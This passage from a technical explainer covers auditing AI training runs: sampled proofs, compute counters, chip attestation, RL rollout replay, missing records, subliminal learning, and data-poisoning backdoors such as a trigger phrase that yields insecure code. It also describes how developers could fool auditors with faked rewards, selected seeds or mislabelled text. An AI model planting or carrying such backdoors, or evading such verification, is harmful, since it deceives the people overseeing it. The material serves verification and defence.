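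The number of entries follows from the formula for sampling segments, with f now standing for the fraction of wrong entries in a table and k for the number of entries drawn. For a miss rate of τ,

(1 − f)^k ≤ τ, so k ≥ ln(1/τ) / −ln(1 − f)

When f is small, −ln(1 − f) is approximately f. With f = 0.01 and τ = 10^−20, ln(1/τ) is 46.05, and dividing by 0.01 gives 4,605 draws. The exact formula gives 4,583, so 4,605 is slightly more than enough: 0.99^4,605 is about 8 × 10^−21, which is below τ.

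One matrix multiplication in the 405-billion-weight model produces a table of 2,048 by 16,384 entries, or 33.6 million in total, and each entry is a sum of 16,384 products. At the proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, checking every entry would take 1,024 GPUs almost 14 hours, while checking 4,605 entries would take them about 7 seconds.

The miss rate of 10^−20 applies only when at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong in a table the auditor checks. If only one of the 33.6 million entries is wrong, the auditor has about a 0.014 percent chance of finding it with 4,605 draws. Attention outputs take more computation to recalculate, so the plan uses only 500 draws for them, and the miss rate when 1 percent of entries are wrong rises to about 0.7 percent. The auditor must also pick a false step to check. If 5 percent of all steps were false, complete proofs of 10 random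 steps would include a false one only 40 percent of the time.

### A running count of computation

The protocol also carries a running total from step to step, which suits a cap on computation. Each step proof includes the calculation

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ cap

where F(t) is the total after step t and F_step is the computation in one step according to the specification. Take the earlier cap of 900 segments. If the count starts at 600 segments' worth at checkpoint 600, the developer can produce valid proofs up to segment 900 and none after that. Another limit, such as a maximum number of tokens or steps, could use the same kind of counter.

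The counter adds up only declared computation, so the auditor needs other checks for undeclared computation. The starting proof would expose layers wider than the specification allows, because their weight tables would be the wrong size. Extra layers would break the link between the last declared layer and the loss. Network witnesses could count extra steps in a run that uses many servers.

Extra data requires sampling. Suppose the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared. Only a fraction 1/α of the steps then used declared data, so if the auditor asks to see the input of Q random steps,

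P(detection) = 1 − α^(−Q)

If a developer trains on twice the declared data, an auditor who makes seven requests will catch it more than 99 percent of the time. If the developer uses only 10 percent extra, the auditor needs 49 requests for the same odds. For a single undeclared batch in a run of 100,000 steps, the formula gives about 460,000 requests, which exceeds the number of steps, so the auditor would have to examine nearly all of them. Sampled proofs are therefore good at enforcing a cap on computation but, like sampled replays, work poorly when one batch is enough to break the rule.

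### Estimated costs and schedule

All the protocol's proving costs are estimates. The table gives them for the 405-billion-weight model, at $2 per GPU-hour.

| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A complete training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

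Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest auditing a mix of 10,000 single operations, 500 layers, 100 groups of six layers and 10 complete steps. This would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of a $100 million training budget. An audit that enforced only a cap on computation might cost $15,000 to $25,000. Deterministic training would cost the developer more than either audit.

At the same prices, proving all 100,000 steps of the example run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. Proving only the 40,000 steps after checkpoint 600 would cost $560 million. Even these proofs would check only samples within each step. An unbroken recursive chain is therefore too expensive for a model of this size, although the sampled version looks affordable in theory.

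The estimates assume that each GPU can process a million equations per second, which the researchers say may be optimistic. The design covers dense models, which use every weight to process every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread across several data centers, or models that send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks.

Hardware faults are another problem, because a developer can explain a mismatch in a replay but can't produce a valid proof that a faulty step was correct. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 100 to 1,000 in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. To keep a complete chain of proofs unbroken, the developer would have to detect each error and return to an earlier state.

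They estimate that a working proof of concept could be ready to deploy within about 36 months, or around mid-2029, if researchers make coordinated progress on 13 open problems. A delay in solving one of the hardest could push back that date, so it is better read as a target than a forecast.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

The riskiest open problem is a proof of backpropagation, which computes the gradient in the backward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write in their overview that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million or more weights. This seems to contradict Kaizen, which proved complete training steps for a network with 10.1 million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also mention zkDL, a system that covers the training of networks with tens of millions of weights.

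Their full description of the problem is narrower. They want a proof for a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with at least a million weights. The proof must cover the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, and its gradients must match the GPU's bit for bit.

| | Type of network | Weights that training changes | Arithmetic in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier | All 10.1 million | Finite field |
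| VeriLoRA | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights | Small added matrices only | Finite field |
| The open problem | Transformer with at least 1 million weights | All | The GPU's own floating-point arithmetic |

The short version of the claim is therefore wrong, but the full version is consistent with Kaizen's result. Researchers have produced cryptographic proofs of backpropagation for models with more than a million weights, but not for a whole transformer with a GPU's exact rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if such a proof were infeasible.

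### Signed statements from the hardware

Attestation, in which a chip in protected mode signs a statement about what it ran, is an option that takes much less computation. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and vouches for the matching public key. When a program starts in this mode, the chip computes a hash of it. At the end of a segment, the program reports the hashes of the starting state, the batches and the final state, and the chip signs them together with the hash of the program.

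For the later part of the example run, the auditor would receive 400 signed statements, check the signatures, confirm that each segment starts from the state in which the last one ended, and match the first state to the certificate for checkpoint 600. This is the same induction as in a chain of proofs, but signatures replace the mathematical proofs, so nobody has to do 1,000 times the original computation to produce them.

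In exchange, the auditor has to trust several parties. The chip's manufacturer vouches for keys, so it could approve a false one, perhaps on its government's orders. The auditor must also trust that the engineers who wrote the firmware and designed the protected mode made no exploitable mistakes, and that nobody tampered with the chips between the factory and the data center. Finally, the auditor must believe that the developer can't break into the protected mode, even though it owns the chips and may have physical access to them for years. A key extracted from a single GPU is enough to defeat the guarantees, since its holder could sign a statement for any segment.

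How acceptable it is to rely on the chip manufacturer depends on the dispute. A company that rents chips for fine-tuning already relies on the manufacturer in many other ways. Such reliance is harder to accept between two rival governments, particularly if the manufacturer is based in one of their countries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider dependence on a few vendors a serious weakness for international verification. They estimate that custom chips built for this purpose would take six to ten years to reach regulators. They add that Nvidia's existing protected mode lacks both the interface and the speed to continuously hash the traffic between chips in a server.

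The auditor still needs to read the program whose hash appears in the statement, because a chip would also sign for a program that labels documents from source X as approved. Similarly, Allen and colleagues observe that a trusted computer can confirm the source of web data, but not that the source was right.

An auditor could require signed statements for all 400 segments and also replay a random sample on hardware from another source. If the developer had forged the statements for 20 segments, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. If only one segment were forged, the auditor would still depend almost entirely on the signature.

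## Training history that hashes and replay cannot verify

A replay, a proof or a signed statement requires a record to check and inputs that can be supplied again. Many runs lack one or the other. Some began before anyone asked developers for commitments, and later training often uses answers, web pages and human ratings that nobody can obtain again.

### Missing records and retired chips

Suppose the developer published no hashes during segments 1 to 600 and releases all of them today. The auditor can still replay segments from the files, but the developer has had time to build a false history around the finished weights. Copies outside the developer's control would limit how much it could falsify, such as a checkpoint it released publicly at the time or a dated backup at a storage company. Without such copies, the auditor can state only that today's record is consistent and that the sampled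 segments replayed correctly. The new hashes do fix the state at checkpoint 600, so the auditor can check later segments as usual.

Deleted checkpoints are easier to replace than deleted data. If checkpoint 741 has been deleted but checkpoint 740 remains, the auditor replays segments 741 and 742 as one segment of 200 steps. The longer replay supports a weaker conclusion unless training is bitwise reproducible.

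An auditor cannot recover a deleted batch by computation. If batch 37 of segment 742 is missing, the replay stops after step 36, and the auditor can resume only if the developer saved the state after step 37. If someone else, such as the original publisher, still has the documents, the auditor can get them, arrange them as the record describes, and accept them if the hash matches. Otherwise the auditor can state that the developer committed to some batch at that point, but not what it contained.

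If the developer trained segment 350 on a type of GPU that nobody runs any more, the auditor can't reproduce the exact bits, even with complete files. Cankaya's software emulator of Nvidia chips needs no GPU at the time of the audit, because Cankaya ran certain chip functions on every possible input beforehand and stored the results. The table for one of these functions, the exponential, is 4 GB. Somebody has to make such tables while the chips still work. The emulator also doesn't yet cover the backward pass, so for now the auditor would have to replay segment 350 on a newer chip and accept results that match within a tolerance.

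Sometimes the chips still run but the auditor can't buy them. For such cases, Choi and colleagues suggest as future work that the developer could repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints closer together. The auditor would apply the same tests to the resulting shorter segments and ask the developer to repeat one of them in the same way, continuing until a segment is small enough to check on the auditor's own machines.

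### Base models without a history

Many developers start from a model that another company published as a file of weights. If checkpoint 0 of the example run were such a file, the auditor could replay everything after it but would have no record of the data, settings and computation that produced the file.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, the root of trust for every later version of a model. They argue that if pre-training can't be verified, nothing built on it can be either. This holds for claims about the whole training history, such as "no batch came from source X", but it is too strong for claims about later training alone. The auditor can still state that the developer started from a particular file and then used only approved data.

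The publisher's description of its training is some evidence about the part that hashes and replay cannot verify, and tests of whether one model was derived from another may link the checkpoint file to a known model. Neither provides the list of training batches. To check compliance with a cap on total computation, the auditor needs a figure for the computation used to train the base model and should label it as the publisher's claim.

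### Experiments that the record leaves out

A complete record of the declared run can still omit the work that shaped it. Developers usually train trial models to choose a learning rate, a mixture of data, or a filter that removes unwanted documents. If some of those trials used a data source that the declared run did not, the declared run still replays perfectly, and its batches contain nothing from that source.

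How much X can influence the final model this way depends on the choice. Picking one learning rate out of 16 passes on at most 4 bits from the trials, since 2^4 is 16. A filter trained on X that keeps or rejects each of a million documents makes a million yes-or-no decisions, so X can have far more influence through it. It therefore makes sense for the auditor to treat such a filter as a model with its own training history.

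The seed formula described earlier doesn't reveal these trials either, because the record of the final run doesn't show how many values of s_rand the developer tried. An account of chip use may reveal unexplained computation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also includes human inspectors and access to staff among the possible means of verification, and asking the engineers may be the only way to learn why they chose a setting. The auditor can state which settings the run used, but not how the developer chose them. As with abandoned segments, a cap on computation has to specify whether trials count, because three hundred trials of one segment each would add 30 percent to the computation of a 1,000-segment run.

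### Replaying a reinforcement learning update

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a set of tasks, usually several times each. Researchers call the full record of one attempt, including any tool use, a rollout. A test, another model or a person gives each rollout a reward. The update then makes the tokens in the higher-reward rollouts more probable, and the model with the new weights generates the next round of rollouts.

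An auditor can check some parts of a round by computation and has to take others from the developer's log.

| Part of the round | What the auditor can do | What depends on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Weight update | Replay it from the logged rollouts and rewards | Where the rollouts and rewards came from |
| Model outputs | Recompute them from the committed weights and seeds | Any tool results that the model had read |
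| Reward from a fixed rule, such as a software test | Apply the rule again | Very little |
| Reward from another model | Run that model again | How somebody trained that model |
| Result from a saved program | Run it again in the saved environment | Whether the run used that environment |
| Live website or human rating | Read the log | The response itself |

GRPO, a common method, compares the rewards for several attempts at the same task. For attempt i with reward r(i), it calculates

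A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose four attempts at a programming task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The values of A are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the update discourages the second attempt. If the developer gives the second attempt a reward of 1 even though it failed the test, the values become 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 and 0.58, and the update encourages it. A replay with the logged rewards produces the same weights as the record, so it passes. The auditor can discover the false reward only by running the test again.

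The replay also needs the probability that the model gave each token when it wrote it. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), current systems generate rollouts with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two give different probabilities for the same weights. Some methods correct for this by weighting each token by a ratio:

k = p / q

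Here q is the probability that the generation program gave the token, and p is the probability that the training program gave it before the update. If q is 0.50 and p is 0.48, k is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96. The developer therefore has to log q for every token. If the model sends tokens to different sub-networks, the log may also need to record which sub-networks each token went to, since *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a method that records these choices during generation and reuses them in training.

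*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary systems with one that had none of these differences and found that the differences alone could make training unstable, so an auditor can't ignore them as rounding noise. Developers can remove them at the source. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents GPU programs that make a widely used generation program and a training program agree bit for bit. With them, p equals q and the auditor can recompute both.

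### Recomputing what the model wrote

Even if an update is correct, the developer could have taken its rollouts from a banned model or written them by hand. To check where they came from, the auditor loads the weights the developer committed to for that round, gives the model the same task, and compares its output with the log.

Cankaya found that the comparison can be exact at normal speed. As in any exact replay, the software has to avoid atomic additions, and the auditor needs to know the type of chip, the software versions and how the work was divided among the chips. The developer also has to record the exact weights, in the number format used, and how many sequences the chips processed together at each step.

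In Cankaya's tests, the number of other sequences made a difference but their content did not, so an auditor could check one rollout without reading the others.

These records cover the arithmetic but not how the program picks a token from the probabilities, so the log must also include the sampling settings and the random seeds that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want developers to commit to.

The developer has to commit to its sampling seeds before the round begins. Suppose it wants to train on answers with a certain slant, which the model produces 1 percent of the time. Without the commitment, it could generate 800 answers, keep the eight or so with the slant, and log only those. Each logged answer would recompute correctly. If the developer had committed to eight seeds for the task in advance, it would have to log whatever those eight produced.

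*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run that already checked rollouts in a similar way. Computers that the trainers didn't trust generated the answers and committed to their calculations. Validators then checked the calculations, the sampling and the plausibility of the data, up to 100 times faster than the answers were generated. They could also check a random selection and penalize invalid work. The developer used these checks on work done by its helpers, so an audit of the developer itself would need validators who answer to someone else.

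Generating rollouts takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, so it matters that auditors can check a random sample. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 randomly chosen sequences gives a 96 percent chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1 percent of all sequences. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and sequences of 6,000 tokens, the arithmetic for this check would occupy about three server processors for a day, or at least 30 if they have to imitate a GPU's rounding. The check would probably still miss a single false rollout.

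### Websites, tools and human ratings

The model's next words often depend on something outside it, such as a program's output, a web page, or a person's judgment. The auditor needs that input to recompute what follows.

Some responses can be reproduced. A software test rerun in a saved environment should give the same result, which is one reason Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks that have fixed reward rules. If another model assigns the rewards, they want a separate commitment for its training. They want the same for the frozen reference model that many methods use to keep the new weights from drifting too far. This model is usually the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, so an earlier certificate may cover it.

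A web page that the model opened in May could have changed or disappeared by August. A matching hash confirms that the developer hasn't changed its copy, but the site may never have sent that text. A public web archive may have a copy from about the same date to compare. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge of the data center could confirm that the data entered the building. If the page arrived encrypted, the developer would need to keep the keys for that connection.

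This gap affects claims that a model was not trained on data from a banned source. A developer could present documents from that source as search results, and the model would process them during training even though they appear in no ordinary data set. The auditor therefore also has to search the tool results for them.

Human ratings are hard to repeat because people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. An auditor can still learn something by having new people repeat many of the logged comparisons, though repeating just one shows little. Suppose raters normally agree on 75 percent of comparisons, but the new raters agree with the log on only 55 percent of 400. That shortfall is about nine standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The log may be false, or the original raters may have had different instructions. Payment records and interviews with the original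 raters could help the auditor find out which.

The log must also identify what produced each piece of text. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a paper on training a programming agent, warns that the surrounding software produces summaries of long conversations, writes to memory, and starts helper agents. In a simple log, all of this looks like the output of the model in training. An auditor who tried to recompute it from the committed weights would find mismatches even in an honest run. A dishonest developer could also hide text from a banned model by labeling it as a summary from the software.

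For a reinforcement learning segment, the auditor can state that the update follows from the logged rollouts and rewards and that, given the logged responses, a sample of the outputs came from the committed weights. The auditor has only the developer's record of how websites and human raters responded, except where outside evidence confirms it.

### Training data written by another model

Developers often train on text that another model wrote, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. A hash can show whether this text has changed, but not how the model that wrote it was trained. An auditor can read every document and still miss a trait that the text passes from that model to the one being trained.

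Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
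4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that human readers and language models acting as judges find little or no trace of the trait in such data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which harmful tendencies, not just harmless preferences, passed to the student.

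Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA fine-tuning, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context, falling from 50.4 percent to 12.9 percent when they asked the question without the general opening instructions the student had received during fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million of them.

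Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that began from different random weights. Tang and colleagues found some, but it was much weaker. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
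| Same model | 97 percent | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 percent | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19 percent | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14 percent | 2.5 |

The risk is therefore greatest when a developer uses its own earlier model to write training data for a close relative. Filtering is unlikely to remove it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals. The new lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in models with 160 million weights, and 5 to 36 percent in a second family of models with a billion weights each. These models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is uncertain.

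It makes sense to treat the teacher as another parent of the finished model, like a model merged into it. If the developer committed to the teacher's weights and seeds, the auditor can recompute a sample of the text to confirm that the teacher generated it. The claim "no batch came from source X" covers only the finished model's own batches. X could still have influenced the model through the teacher, so a claim that X had no influence needs a certificate for the teacher too. If the text came from another company's online service, the auditor can state only that the developer trained on it and where the developer says it came from.

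### Harmful behavior from a faithful history

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't make a model safe. Suppose an outsider slips documents containing a rare phrase, always followed by insecure code, into an approved data set, and the developer trains on them without noticing. Every hash matches and every segment replays, because the developer did exactly what the record describes. But the model has learned to write insecure code when the phrase appears in its input.

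Testing the finished model may not reveal this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient test that only runs the model on chosen inputs can detect it. Second, for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, the trainer can add a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. To plant this second kind, the trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and needs to control only the random numbers. The second result doesn't cover every way of training a neural network.

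Auditors have good reason to require random numbers that the developer can't choose, such as those generated from a seed derived from the data set. This would not remove a backdoor introduced through the data.

But Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, identifies a weakness in such backdoors when the attacker plants the trigger only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model the rule that decides which inputs set off the backdoor, a defender can learn the same rule by running the same training on an equal number of labeled examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

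The defender needs examples labeled as triggering the backdoor, and Kaneko's result doesn't address how to notice that a backdoor exists in the first place. An auditor with a faithful record may have all the poisoned documents on file without knowing which they are. The record becomes more useful after an incident. If users find 20 inputs that cause the bad behavior, the auditor can search the committed data for similar text and identify the segments where that text entered.

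### A gap at segments 700 to 720

Suppose a disk failure destroyed the batches for segments 700 to 720 and the checkpoints between them. Checkpoints 699 and 720 survive and match the hashes that the developer published during the run. The gap covers 21 segments, or 2.1 percent of the run. The auditor can still check 379 of the 400 segments from 601 to 1,000.

Whether the gap matters depends on the claim being checked. If the claim is that the run stayed under a cap of 1,100 segments' worth of computation, the auditor may be able to limit how much could have happened in the gap. The rest of the run accounts for 979 segments. If independent records show that the cluster could have completed at most 30 segments between the two checkpoints, the total is at most 1,009, which is under the cap.

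The claim "no batch came from source X" is much harder to support. Random sampling doesn't help, because an auditor who draws a missing segment, such as 710, has nothing to replay. The cautious rule is to count every missing segment as a violation, since a developer could otherwise delete whatever it wanted to hide. The audit described earlier was designed to catch 20 violating segments among the last 400, and the gap alone contains 21. The auditor has four options.

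| Option | Additional training | What the auditor can state if the checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | None | No violation found since checkpoint 720, and no opinion on the gap |
| Retrain from checkpoint 699 | 301 segments | The full claim, for the new model |
| Test the current model | None | The tests found no sign of X |
| Refuse | None | No opinion on the claim |

Retraining is expensive because rerunning the 21 missing segments with new batches would produce a different checkpoint 720, so the developer would also have to rerun the 280 segments after it. If the whole run cost $100 million, retraining from checkpoint 699 would cost about $30.1 million. The auditor would first have to accept segments 601 to 699, which would make checkpoint 699 the last certified state. Retraining would also produce a new model that needs its own safety tests.

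Testing the checkpoints takes far less compute than replay. The auditor can compare how well checkpoints 699 and 720 predict documents from X, measure how far the weights moved, and look for traces of older segments in checkpoint 720. Passing all three tests could show that a switch to an unrelated run is very unlikely. Harack and colleagues recommend combining verification tools because each has weaknesses. But all three tests could miss a few banned documents in 2,100 steps of training.

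Suppose the law forbids the sale of any model trained on X. A claim that covers only the training since checkpoint 720 doesn't satisfy that law, and the tests can't rule out earlier training on a few documents from X. The auditor should therefore refuse to certify the existing model and offer to audit a new one that the developer retrains from checkpoint 699. If a customer only wants assurance about the developer's work since checkpoint 720, the narrower claim is enough and the developer doesn't have to retrain.

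A second copy of the batches would have avoided the choice. If each batch holds 4 million tokens at about 4 bytes per token, the 2,100 missing batches would fill about 34 GB, roughly 4 percent of the size of one 16-bit checkpoint of the 405-billion-weight model. With that copy, the auditor could have replayed the gap from checkpoint 699 for about $2.1 million.
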